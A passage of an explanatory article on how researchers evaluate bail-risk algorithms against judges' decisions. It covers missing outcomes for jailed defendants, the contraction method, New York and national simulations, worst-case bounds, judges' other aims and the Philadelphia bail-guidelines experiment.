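Here *x* is the risk based on the recorded features, and *z* is how much someone with the judge's private information should adjust it. In the tattoo example, *x* is 20% for all 100 defendants, while *z* is +40 percentage points for those with the tattoo and −10 percentage points for the rest.

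The judge's payoff is

−*a*·*y*·*R* − *b*·(1 − *R*)

where *R* is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not, *a* is the harm of a missed date and *b* is the harm of jail. This gives the same risk threshold as before, *b*/*a*, below which the judge does best to release. But the judge has to go by an assessment of risk, which may differ from *x* + *z*. The judge may misread the private information, or respond to something else, *w*, that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as a bad mood.

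Now take a group of defendants with the same *x*. The jailed ones would have missed court at a rate of *x* + E[*z* | jailed, *x*], where the second term is their average *z*. Imputation gives them the rate of the released ones, which is *x* + E[*z* | released, *x*]. The *x* cancels out when we subtract the true rate from the imputed one, so the error is

E[*z* | released, *x*] − E[*z* | jailed, *x*]

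In the tattoo example this is −10 − 40, or −50 points, which is the gap between the imputed 10% and the true 60%.

If judges use private information well, they jail the people with higher *z*. The error is then negative, and releasing jailed people looks safer than it is. If judges depart from the recorded features only because of their moods, the two groups have the same average *z* and imputation produces no error. So the size of the error depends on how good the judges are, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. Better predictions wouldn't solve this. The New York model's predictions closely matched outcomes among released defendants, but a prediction of 10% for young defendants in the tattoo example would also match outcomes among those released.

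### Contraction

Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom the judge jailed, so researchers can't know what would have happened if a simulated policy had released them. When the policy instead jails someone whom the judge released, the records show whether that person missed court, and jail would have prevented any missed appearance. Researchers can therefore evaluate a policy that only adds detentions without guessing at any outcomes.

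Contraction uses this fact to compare judges with an algorithm. Researchers start with the people whom lenient judges released and remove those with the highest predicted risk first, until the release rate falls to that of stricter judges. They then compare the number of missed court dates among the people who remain with the number among those the stricter judges released. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the method and tried it on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

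Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks the 10 it rates riskiest, and according to court records, 5 of them missed court. Detaining all 10 would leave 80 people released, of whom 10 missed court.

| | Released | Failures to appear |
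|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 15 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 80 | 10 |

Jailing more people tends to reduce failures, however they are chosen. Picking 10 of the 90 at random would prevent between 1 and 2 failures on average. Compared with the lenient judge, the strict judge has 3 fewer failures and the algorithm has 5 fewer. If 3 of the 5 failures the algorithm prevents were among the 6 riskiest people, it could match the strict judge with 6 extra detentions instead of 10.

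Every number in the table comes from something that happened. The 80 people left at the end were all actually released, so their outcomes are on record. The people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so nobody has to estimate what they would have done if released. The method does require the two caseloads to be alike, so the researchers worked hard to check that New York's cases reached judges more or less at random.

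The comparison of totals is fair even if the two judges disagree about who is risky and the strict judge released several people whom the lenient judge would have jailed. Training only on released defendants also doesn't give the algorithm an unfair advantage. If the gaps in its training data made its predictions less accurate, it would select lower-risk defendants to detain, and contraction would show fewer failures prevented.

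With contraction, researchers can also tell whether a judge misjudges risk or tolerates more of it, which they can't tell from a single judge's records. A stricter judge, who jails people at a lower level of risk, should first jail the riskiest people whom a lenient judge would release. If the stricter judge jails safer people instead, a different view of the harm of jail doesn't explain the choice.

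### What New York's stricter judges did

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to judges grouped into fifths by leniency, starting with the most lenient. Judges in the second fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer defendants than those in the first. They could have taken all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, a group larger than 6.6% because the most lenient judges had already jailed some of its members. Only 33.2% of the extra people jailed came from that group. The rest were lower-risk defendants, spread throughout the distribution of predicted risk.

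The stricter judges took risk into account when choosing whom else to jail. Of the extra people they jailed, 33.2% came from the riskiest 12.0%. Random selection would have drawn only about 8% from that group, because it made up about 8% of the people the lenient judges released. Still, the algorithm rated most of the extra people jailed as safer than others whom the stricter judges released.

If the stricter judges jailed people whose records suggested they were safe because they had noticed something alarming in court, failures should have fallen at least as much as they would have under the algorithm's choices. The researchers compared the two drops, each relative to the number of failures under the most lenient fifth of judges. The figures below for jailing defendants at random are calculated from the release rates.

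| | Second fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detentions, compared with the most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Drop in failures from as many random detentions | about 8% | about 16% |
| Drop in failures under the judges | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Drop in failures if detaining by predicted risk | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra detentions the algorithm needs to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

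Across the four stricter fifths of judges, detaining defendants by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction as the judges with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number. The algorithm's advantage over the strictest fifth was smaller. It would have matched those judges' reduction with 50.3% as many extra detentions, or achieved a 62.3% larger reduction with the same number.

 

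The judges' extra detentions did only slightly better than random ones would have. Those by the second fifth of judges cut failures by 9.9%, compared with about 8% for random detentions. Whatever these judges noticed in court helped them little in choosing whom else to jail.

Chance may have made the algorithm look slightly better than it is, since some judges will have been in the most lenient fifth only because they got unusually reliable defendants that month.

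### Were the lenient judges simply better?

The contracted group consists of the defendants still released after the lenient judges chose the first detentions and the algorithm chose the rest. It had fewer failures than the stricter judges' released defendants, but the lenient judges' choices may explain the difference. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting gang tattoos, for example, and the stricter judges missed them, the lenient judges' released defendants would be safer than their records would lead one to predict. The algorithm would then have an advantage in the comparison because it started with a safer group.

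To credit the algorithm with the improvement, we have to assume that lenient and strict judges use private information equally well. Specifically, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those whom lenient judges release must have the same average *z* as those whom strict judges release. Without this assumption, contraction still shows that the lenient judges and the algorithm together outperform the stricter judges, but not that the algorithm would improve on the lenient judges.

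Kleinberg and colleagues tested the assumption by training a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then using it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. In the tattoo example, a lenient judge who spots tattoos releases young people who miss court 10% of the time, so the model would predict 10% for any young defendant. That would be too low for a strict judge who overlooks tattoos and releases young people who miss court 20% of the time. In New York, however, the model's predictions closely matched the actual failure rates in all four stricter fifths, and across the whole range of risk.

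This is good evidence that the lenient judges had no special skill, but it isn't conclusive, because two effects could cancel out. Strict judges jail more people, so if they use private information at all well, the people they release should be somewhat safer than predicted from the lenient judges' cases. If strict judges are also less skilled, the people they release should be somewhat riskier. To cancel out, the two effects would have to be about equal in every fifth, which would be quite a coincidence.

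The working paper also compares judges with themselves, which avoids the question of whether one judge is more skilled than another. The same judge often released more people in some cells, such as one month's Monday cases at a courthouse, than in others. The researchers fitted the regression

*y* = γ₀ + γ₁·*m*(*x*) + γ₂·(judge's release rate in this cell − judge's overall release rate) + error

where *m*(*x*) is the algorithm's predicted risk. They reasoned that if judges used private information well, failures should be lower than predicted in the cells where a judge released more people, so γ₂ should be negative. The estimate was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012. A judge who released 10 points more people than usual would therefore have a failure rate about 0.1 points higher than predicted, which is indistinguishable from no difference. By comparison, γ₁ was 0.970, so defendants with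 a predicted risk 10 points higher did fail about 10 points more often.

The result near zero is hard to interpret because it could also come from a mixture of two opposite effects. If a judge releases more people one month because they seem more reliable in person, and the judge is right, fewer will fail than predicted. If the judge releases more people because of a forgiving mood, the extra people may be ones the judge would normally have had good reason to jail, and more will fail than predicted. The calibration check is the stronger of the two tests.

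### The lesson from radiology

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) raise a more general challenge in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, which studies how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. In *Selection with Skills*, a summary of the research for a seminar, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they declared clear turned out to be ill. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would have missed fewer cases.

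Chan and colleagues explain this by differences in skill. Radiologists consider it worse to miss a case than to diagnose a healthy patient. Those who struggle to tell sick patients from healthy ones therefore diagnose more people, but they still miss some who are ill. In the researchers' model, skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They warn that studies relying on which professional happened to get a case can produce badly misleading results if they ignore differences in skill.

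The same could happen in court. A judge who is bad at assessing defendants' risk, and dreads releasing someone who then disappears, might jail more people to be safe. Strict judges would then tend to be less skilled, and contraction would make the algorithm look better than it is.

The New York figures don't show the radiologists' pattern, at least on average. The second most lenient fifth of judges released about 8% fewer people than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures, so the failure rate among the people they released was slightly lower. For the four stricter fifths together, the rate was about 4% lower than for the most lenient fifth. It should have been higher if the strict judges had been less skilled by as much as the less skilled radiologists were. A smaller difference in skill is still possible, since the rate would have been even lower if the strict judges had used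 private information better.

Skill matters even more for studies that use judges' leniency to estimate what jail does to people. These studies usually assume monotonicity, meaning that a strict judge would jail everyone whom a more lenient judge would jail. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* cites Chan, Gentzkow and Yu as arguing that this amounts to requiring the data to be consistent with all judges being equally skilled. The paper proposes a weaker version, which compares only judges who share certain recorded characteristics. For example, eight judges grouped by two yes-or-no characteristics could form four pairs. Monotonicity would have to hold only within each pair, so judges in different pairs could differ in skill. Contraction doesn't need either version of monotonicity, because it never requires two judges to rank defendants the same way.

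### Other ways to handle the missing outcomes

Contraction can only simulate detaining more defendants, while most people who want to reform bail would like to release more. When the New York researchers simulated releasing more, they had to fill in outcomes for people in jail. Several later methods are meant to make such guesses more reliable, or at least to show how uncertain they are.

A common approach is to give more weight to released people who resemble those in jail. If judges released only one in five defendants of a certain type, each of those released counts five times. This fails when judges release nobody of that type. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this will often happen, because the cases that experts find easiest to reject never have outcomes in the data. Reweighting also can't correct for information that judges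 have but the data lacks. In the tattoo example, it would count the 80 young people without tattoos more heavily but still predict a failure rate of 10%.

If experts nearly always reject a certain type of case, their agreement may be informative. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes into a single set of labels. The researchers tested this in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are known only for calls that a worker decides to look into. Because the data were simulated, they could score each method against the outcomes of every case. The combined labels gave the best results except where the researchers expected the method to fail. For bail, the approach would mean treating near-unanimous detention as a sign of high risk. That seems reasonable if judges agree because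 they have seen the same warning sign, but dangerous if they share the same prejudice.

Another option is to give a range rather than a single estimate, which statisticians call partial identification. In the tattoo example, 8 of the 80 released defendants missed court, and anywhere from none to all of the 20 jailed ones might have. Releasing everyone would therefore lead to between 8 and 28 missed dates. A researcher might narrow this range by assuming that jailed defendants are at least as risky as released ones with the same recorded features, but no more than three times as risky. The range is then 10 to 14. The true figure is 20, outside the narrower range, because the assumption is false. But the assumption is at least stated explicitly, so others can dispute it.

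*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticises earlier computer science methods for assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that without that assumption, as when the judge has information the algorithm lacks, the data only partly determine how well an algorithm could perform. Determining it exactly requires that jailed and released people with the same recorded features be equally risky on average, and that every type of defendant have some chance of release.

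In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) praises techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the rules of thumb in current use. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated them on a real criminal justice case. According to D'Amour, the problem is hard to solve because high stakes make careful testing of a new system necessary but have also led people to trust only humans to decide, so the only data come from human decisions.

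### Five guesses in Pennsylvania

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) shows how much the guesses matter in practice. Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020 to train three types of model to predict failure to appear. They treated a defendant's outcome as unknown if detention had probably produced it. This included the outcomes of people who hadn't paid their bail, 99.3% of whom came to court, typically because they were in jail. They then tried five ways of handling the unknown outcomes.

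| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome, usually an appearance | They would have come to court if released |
| Count them all as failures | The judge was right to expect them to miss court |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but reweight the rest | The data include everything that affected the decision |
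| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | The measure of similarity captures what matters |

The choice among these methods changed the models' predictions more than the choice of model did. It also changed which features the models relied on, although the main charge and the type of attorney were among the top three under every method. Reweighting gave almost the same results as leaving detained defendants out.

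Accuracy scores were little help in choosing between the methods. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, every combination of model and method scored between 9.8 and 11.5 for defendants with known outcomes. The scores don't measure accuracy for jailed defendants, the group on which the methods disagree. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the first two treatments, though implausible as predictions, could serve as lower and upper limits on the risk.

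They also raise a legal objection to filling in outcomes. A defendant can dispute a recorded failure to appear by showing that it didn't happen, but can't disprove a claim about what would have happened if they had been released. If a model counts every detained person as a failure, its high risk scores may also lead judges to detain more people like them, and those detentions then become further evidence of risk.

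The Pennsylvania researchers removed the magistrate's identity from their models because it should be irrelevant to whether a defendant comes to court. That makes sense for prediction, but contraction requires knowing who decided each case in order to distinguish lenient judges from strict ones.

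## How much crime or jailing a risk ranking could save

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated two policies to find out how much courts might gain from using the algorithm's predictions. They compare the first to a driver-assist system that warns a driver who is drifting out of lane, and the second to an autopilot that the driver can override.

The driver-assist policy warns a judge who is about to release someone above a set level of predicted risk. If judges followed every warning at a level of about 40%, the share of defendants in jail would rise by 2.9 percentage points and failures to appear would fall by 11.8%. At a level of about 31%, the share in jail would rise by 6.7 points and failures to appear would fall by 23.4%. Like contraction, this policy only adds detentions, so these estimates don't depend on guesses about missing outcomes.

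Re-ranking replaces the judges' decisions with an algorithm's. The algorithm orders all defendants by predicted risk and jails the riskiest first until it reaches a chosen jailing rate. The researchers estimate that this would reduce failures to appear by 14.4% to 24.7% at the judges' jailing rate, or reduce the number of people jailed by 18.5% to 41.9% at the judges' failure-to-appear rate. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

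### Running the simulation

The simulation uses the model already described to rank the defendants in the test cases. A second model, trained on a separate 40% of the working cases, fills in the missing outcomes.

For each defendant released under the ranking, the simulation uses the person's actual outcome if the judge also released them. If the judge jailed them, it uses the failure rate of released defendants with similar recorded features.

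Using a second model to supply outcomes reduces the risk that chance patterns in the ranking model's training cases also distort the evaluation. Suppose the few 50-year-olds with a fraud charge in those cases all happened to come to court. The ranking model would then rate such people as very safe and release them, and if it also supplied their outcomes, it would record them as having come to court. A model trained on other cases is unlikely to make the same error. It can still make the gang-tattoo mistake, though, since neither model's data include what the judge saw.

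Failure rates in this simulation are shares of all defendants, including those in jail, because rates based only on released defendants would be hard to compare between policies that release different numbers of people. By this measure, the judges' failure rate is 11.3%. The figures below show the top of each range for 1,000 defendants.

| | Jailed | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
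| Re-ranking, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Re-ranking, same number of failures | about 153 | 113 |

A court could also choose a point between the last two rows and get some of each benefit. The researchers don't have to decide how to weigh missed court dates against time in jail, because re-ranking reduces one without increasing the other, compared with the judges' decisions.

The cut in jailing looks surprisingly large compared with the cut in failures. Moving from the second row to the third releases 111 more people and adds 28 failures, so about three in four of those people would come to court. At the jailing rate New York's judges chose, the next person the ranking would release was still fairly low-risk. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the risk of each additional person released starts to climb quickly only after much deeper cuts in jailing.

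### If jailed defendants were riskier than they looked

These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. To test this assumption's effect, the researchers recalculated the estimates as if jailed defendants were riskier than similar released defendants.

The researchers raised the predicted risk for only some of the jailed defendants. Suppose that, of 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges in general release 75 and the most lenient fifth of judges release 85. The people whom the lenient judges release fail at about the predicted rate, as the earlier calibration check showed. If 20% of the 75 fail and 20% of the 85 fail, then about 20% of the extra 10 must fail too, so the researchers left the predictions for those 10 unchanged.

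The remaining 15 are people whom even the lenient judges jail, and no released group can show how they would behave. The researchers multiplied their predicted risk by a number, α, with a ceiling of 100%:

assumed risk = min(1, α × predicted risk)

If α is 1, the 15 produce 3 failures. If α is 3, they produce 9. If α is infinite, all 15 miss court. The gains shrink as α rises:

| α | Fewer failures, same jailing | Less jailing, same failures |
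|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.25 | 24.1% | 40.1% |
| 1.5 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Infinite | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The bottom row is meant as a worst case. The most lenient judges jailed 17.1% of defendants, including some with short records and low predicted risk, and the row assumes that all of them would have missed court if released. Judges are unlikely to be that accurate, since stricter judges did only slightly better than chance when they picked extra people to detain. The middle rows are more plausible. Even if the people whom lenient judges jailed were twice as risky as their records suggest, re-ranking would keep more than four-fifths of its gain, whether that gain is taken as less crime or less jailing.

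The percentages in the bottom row, however, don't match the rates that Kleinberg and colleagues list alongside them in their working paper. Those rates are a 10.49% failure rate at the judges' jailing rate and a 23.43% jailing rate at the judges' failure rate. Compared with the judges' 11.34% and 26.4%, these are reductions of only about 7.5% and 11%. The researchers rely on 14.4% and 18.5% in their discussion and don't explain the mismatch. The other rows agree with their underlying rates to within about two points. If the listed rates are correct, the lower bounds are a good deal lower, though re-ranking still does better than the judges.

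The worst case still relies on the predictions for people like the 10 in the example, so it isn't the worst possible in every respect. Those predictions could also be too low if the lenient judges had some special skill that the calibration check missed.

### Most of the gain comes from detaining people

Re-ranking at a fixed jailing rate amounts to a series of swaps. The algorithm jails the riskiest person the judges released and frees the safest person they jailed, then repeats this with the next pair.

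The researchers divided each swap into two steps by comparing both people with an average defendant. Suppose the average risk is 15%, the released person's risk is 60% and the jailed person's is 10%. The swap lowers expected failures by 0.5. Jailing the 60% person instead of an average defendant accounts for 0.45 of that, and releasing the 10% person instead of an average defendant accounts for 0.05.

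Across all the swaps, most of the gain comes from the detentions, because the average risk is so low. Freeing a perfectly reliable person can't prevent more than 0.15 of a failure compared with freeing an average one, while jailing someone very risky can prevent several times that. Partway through the swaps, the algorithm runs out of jailed people with below-average risk and starts to free people who are riskier than average. These swaps still reduce failures because the people it jails are even riskier.

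The estimate of fewer failures is more trustworthy than the estimate of less jailing, because it relies more on people whom judges released, whose outcomes are on record. The estimate of less jailing relies more on releasing people whom judges jailed, whose outcomes had to be estimated. In the worst case, by the researchers' percentages, the reduction in failures shrinks to 58% of its original size and the reduction in jailing to 44%. Using the New York study to argue for emptying jails therefore means relying on the less certain estimate.

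### Checks within New York

The algorithm did better than each of the 25 busiest judges, though the size of the gain varied. It produced fewer failures at the same release rate and more releases at the same failure rate. These judges heard 47.2% of the test cases, about 2,100 each on average, so the overall result did not come only from a few bad judges with very large caseloads.

Full jails might also have explained the algorithm's advantage over the judges. A judge may have to release risky people in a week when the jail is full, then can detain safer ones the next week when it has room. An algorithm that ranks both weeks' defendants together faces no such limit. The researchers required it to match the judges' release rate in every three-month period, then in every borough, then in every borough and period together. Its failure rate stayed between 8.5% and 8.6% when it jailed the same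 share of defendants as the judges, and it jailed between 15.3% and 15.6% of defendants when it matched their failure rate. This test could still have missed jails that filled up for only a week or two.

The gains also persisted when a model trained only on earlier years re-ranked defendants from early 2013. At the judges' jailing rate, its ranking gave a failure rate of 8.5%, the same as in the main analysis. Matching the judges' failure rate required jailing only 13.4% of defendants, compared with about 15.3% in the main analysis.

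The "lock box" was meant for the final check, but Kleinberg and colleagues had not yet opened it when they wrote the working paper, so none of the figures above comes from it.

### Forty other counties

To see whether the gains were specific to New York, the researchers repeated the exercise with US Department of Justice data on 151,461 defendants. The department had sampled 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties and collected felony cases filed there on certain days in May, in selected years from 1990 to 2009. In this test, the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be re-arrested.

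Judges in these counties released 61.6% of defendants, and 30.6% of those released missed court or were re-arrested. As in New York, judges often released the people ranked riskiest. They released 52.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 76.6% of those released missed court or were re-arrested.

Ranking defendants by risk would have cut these failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or cut jailing by 24.5% at the same failure rate. The algorithm had to match the judges' release rate within each county and year. Otherwise it could have released nearly everyone in the safest counties and jailed nearly everyone in the most dangerous, which no local judge could do.

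Both national percentages are smaller than New York's, partly because the national rates started higher. Per 1,000 defendants, re-ranking would prevent about 35 failures nationally and 28 in New York, though the national count includes re-arrests. It would spare about 94 people from jail nationally and 111 in New York.

The national result is weaker evidence than the New York one. The national data don't identify judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones. That rules out both contraction and the worst-case calculation, which depends on knowing whom the lenient judges released. The 18.8% and 24.5% therefore correspond to the top of the New York ranges, with no matching lower bound. They do show that judges in many places released predictably risky people over two decades, so New York's judges were probably not unusually bad at ranking defendants.

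### What the savings depend on

All these figures are potential gains from a policy that no court had adopted. In the simulation, judges follow the ranking in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a tool as advice, and noted that the gains would shrink or grow depending on how well judges chose when to override it. Court records from before the tool existed can't show which would happen.

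The simulation also assumes that everyone else behaves as before. Police might charge people differently once they knew how a charge affected the ranking, and defendants might take court dates less seriously if they expected to be released regardless. Re-arrests raise another problem, which affects the national figures. If a drug seller is jailed and someone else takes over the sales, the number of crimes may not change. Missed court dates don't have this problem, because jailing one defendant doesn't cause another to miss a hearing.

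The simulation assigns each jailed person it frees the failure rate of similar released people, some of whom had posted bail. This assumes that the court could set a bail amount that the person could pay and that would work equally well. The error is probably modest in New York, where most releases were on recognizance, with no money at stake.

The 41.9% is also a share of defendants and doesn't account for how long each one stays in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues describe it in the working paper's abstract as a cut in jail populations, but the number of occupied beds would fall by that much only if the people freed would have stayed as long, on average, as the people still detained. The researchers point out that American jails hold more than 700,000 people at any time, so even a modest percentage cut would mean many fewer people in jail. The 24.5% national figure is a better starting point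 for the whole country than New York's.

Two of the New York researchers later made a broader case for such tools. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the return on public money spent on algorithms in criminal justice, regulation, medicine and education. Their measure divides a policy's benefits by its net cost to the government, and counts as infinite when a beneficial policy pays for itself. The return was infinite in every field, which they called a "free lunch". They still did not conclude that governments should necessarily adopt these algorithms widely, and called for much more work on developing and carefully evaluating them.

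## Whether judges are mistaken or have other aims, including racial equity

The gains from re-ranking are proof of judges' mistakes only if judges want what the algorithm delivers, which is fewer missed court dates and fewer people in jail. A judge with another aim might knowingly accept more missed dates to achieve it. Because the algorithm doesn't measure that aim, a comparison with it could wrongly make the judge look mistaken. Kleinberg and colleagues call this error omitted payoff bias.

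Suppose a judge has to jail one of two defendants. The first has a 40% chance of missing court if released and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. The second has a 20% chance of missing court and a 15% chance of committing a violent crime. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would recommend jailing the first. But if the judge thinks a violent crime does ten times as much harm as a missed date, releasing the first defendant has an expected harm of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and releasing the second has an expected harm of 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, so the judge is right to jail the second.

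Here the judge cares about an outcome that the algorithm doesn't predict, whereas in the gang-tattoo problem the judge has information about the predicted outcome that the algorithm lacks. Contraction doesn't help here, because extra detentions that did little to prevent missed court dates might have prevented a good deal of violence.

Omitted payoff bias is also why the researchers studied bail rather than sentencing, where judges weigh remorse and retribution as well as risk. Bail judges have fewer legitimate aims, so researchers can test the likely aims other than risk one at a time.

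### Judges who worry about violence

New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, but they may also have considered whether the defendant was dangerous. Joseph Glancey, who headed Philadelphia's Municipal Court, wrote that most judges are "subjectively concerned with the dangerousness of defendants but do not acknowledge this openly". His comment appears in the foreword to *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, a 1984 National Institute of Justice report on an experiment in that court.

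New York's judges did not prevent more violence than an algorithm that ignores it, as they should have if they were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence. Kleinberg and colleagues trained versions of the algorithm on different outcomes and used each version to re-rank defendants, jailing as many people as the judges did. The table shows how each outcome changed compared with the judges' decisions.

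| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Missed court dates | All re-arrests | Re-arrests for violence | Re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% | −11.1% | −15.0% | −13.3% |
| Any re-arrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −30.9% | −40.9% |
| Violent re-arrest | −2.5% | −9.1% | −43.2% | −57.2% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −42.8% | −57.3% |

Every figure in the table is a reduction, so each version of the algorithm would have done better than a judge trying to minimise any weighted sum of these four harms. A judge who cared mostly about the gravest crimes should have come close to the results in the bottom row, where re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery fall from about 14 per 1,000 defendants to 6. Instead, the judges did worse on these crimes than an algorithm designed only to predict who would miss court.

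The same pattern held in the national data, where an algorithm trained on a single outcome still did better than the judges in every category of crime.

The evidence on violence is somewhat weaker than the evidence on missed court dates. Some jailed defendants may have threatened a witness or frightened the judge in ways the records don't show. The working paper's worst-case calculation covers only missed court dates, and no one has shown that the reductions in violence would hold under similar worst-case assumptions.

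### Full jails and unaffordable bail

There are two reasons to doubt that judges wanted to jail the right people but lacked the space. First, the algorithm's gains barely changed when the researchers made it match the judges' release rate in each quarter of the year. Second, a shortage of space can't explain why stricter judges used their extra detentions on lower-risk people, because contraction compares lenient and strict judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and so had roughly the same jail space.

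Judges may misjudge how much bail a defendant can raise, and this explanation is harder to rule out. If a judge sets bail at $5,000 to keep a risky defendant in jail and a cousin pays it, the judge was wrong about the cousin's savings rather than the defendant's risk, but the records show a release.

Judges chose to release some very risky defendants on recognizance, which requires no payment, so misjudged bail amounts don't explain those releases. The riskiest 1% of defendants released on recognizance missed court 59.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the riskiest 1% of all released defendants.

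But the test covers only one of the two kinds of error. A judge may also set bail at $500 for a low-risk defendant, expecting the defendant to pay and go home. If the defendant can't raise the money, the judge appears in the records to have jailed a low-risk defendant. New York defendants often stayed in jail on small amounts, so some apparent mistakes about whom to jail may have been mistakes about what defendants could pay. A better prediction of who will miss court would correct these mistakes only if it persuaded the judge not to ask for money at all.

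### Jobs and families

A judge might also want to release some defendants because jail would harm them more than it would harm others. The risk threshold defined earlier is the harm of jail divided by the harm of a missed court date, so it should be higher for a defendant who, if jailed, would lose a job and leave two children without a parent. A judge could then reasonably release this parent at a 40% risk of missing court and jail someone with no dependants at a 30% risk.

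Some New York judges may have given jobs and family ties extra weight out of sympathy, although the statute didn't allow it. Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't check, because their data don't include employment or family status.

They tested this indirectly, by looking at whether judges change their decisions when given a statistical guideline. A judge who is already balancing risk against jobs, families and other concerns has no reason to change. Judges who do change were probably making mistakes by their own standards. An experiment in Philadelphia three decades earlier had given some judges such a guideline.

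### The Philadelphia experiment

Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1984), who wrote the Philadelphia report, had first studied 4,800 bail decisions and designed guidelines with a committee of the court's judges. The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge severity and 5 levels of risk, with risk estimated from how often similar defendants had missed court or been re-arrested. Each of the 75 cells suggested release without payment, a range of cash bail, or a choice between the two.

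From January 1981 to March 1982, eight judges chosen at random used the guidelines, while eight others set bail as usual. Those using the guidelines could depart from them but were asked to note their reasons. The researchers collected 120 cases from each judge, 1,920 in all, with equal numbers from each of six grades of charge. They classified the other eight judges' cases on the same grid to see how often their decisions matched the guidelines.

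| Decision suggested by the guidelines | Match, judges with guidelines | Match, judges without |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 84% | 71% |
| Release without payment or low cash bail | 92% | 84% |
| Cash bail | 65% | 38% |
| All cases | 76% | 57% |

These figures exclude one guidelines judge, who misunderstood the procedure and decided before looking at the grid. His decisions matched it 59% of the time, about as often as those of judges who never saw it. Including him would lower the 76% to about 74%.

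The guidelines also made bail more consistent. Among defendants charged with the most serious felonies, the middle half of bail amounts covered a range of $3,650 with the guidelines and $9,350 without them, according to the National Institute of Justice report.

Kleinberg and colleagues read the change in behaviour as a sign that judges had been mispredicting risk. That is plausible, but the guidelines contained more than predictions. The judges' own committee had helped to rank the charges, and the suggested decisions drew on the court's past practice. A judge who had not misjudged anyone's risk might still have followed the guidelines to stay in line with colleagues, because the head of the court supported the project, or to avoid writing down a reason for departing from them.

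Judges attributed only 4 of 197 departures from the guidelines to community ties, and the defendant's job was not among the listed reasons. They most often cited the defendant's criminal record, history of court appearances or current charge, all of which the grid already took into account. So the judges don't seem to have been overriding the guidelines to protect people's jobs and families. But they gave no reason for 35% of the departures, and some may have preferred not to admit to sympathy.

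It is even less clear whether the guidelines improved decisions. According to the working paper, judges with the guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. This is true of release without payment. They released 81% of people charged with the least serious misdemeanours this way, compared with 73% for the other judges. For second-degree felonies, the figures were 18% and 30%.

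But the judges who used the guidelines also set lower bail, which offset much of the change. Where the grid suggested cash bail, they released 14% of people without payment, compared with 21% for the other judges, but their median bail was $1,500 instead of $2,500. About 47% of defendants in each group spent more than a day in jail. The guidelines therefore changed how judges dealt with higher-risk defendants more than how many of them went to jail.

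The published version of the New York study adds that releases and failures both rose in the Philadelphia experiment, so its effect on welfare is unclear. The rise in releases must have been small, because the National Institute of Justice report found that 27% of defendants in both groups spent more than a day in jail, and that 14% of the guidelines group were still there after 90 days, compared with 16% of the other group. The report's official summary is more favourable and credits the guidelines with limiting misconduct among released defendants.

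*Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011), by David Abrams and Chris Rohlfs, used the experiment to weigh the costs of jail, lost freedom, flight and new crimes for felony defendants. It estimated that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. The best bail levels it found were close to those judges had set before the reform, although the estimates were imprecise. Judges may therefore have set bail at about the right level on average, but inconsistently from case to case.

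The experiment is reasonable evidence that judges could have done better by their own standards. But it involved only 16 judges, and it doesn't show that following the guidelines made anyone better off.

### Can a ranking reduce racial disparity as well?

Judges may also care about racial equity. A judge worried about how many Black people were in jail might release a Black defendant despite a somewhat high risk of flight. An algorithm could then outperform the judge simply by jailing more Black people. Before the New York study, the law professor Bernard Harcourt argued in 2010 that risk-assessment tools would significantly worsen racial disparities in criminal justice, and Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, warned in 2014 that they might.

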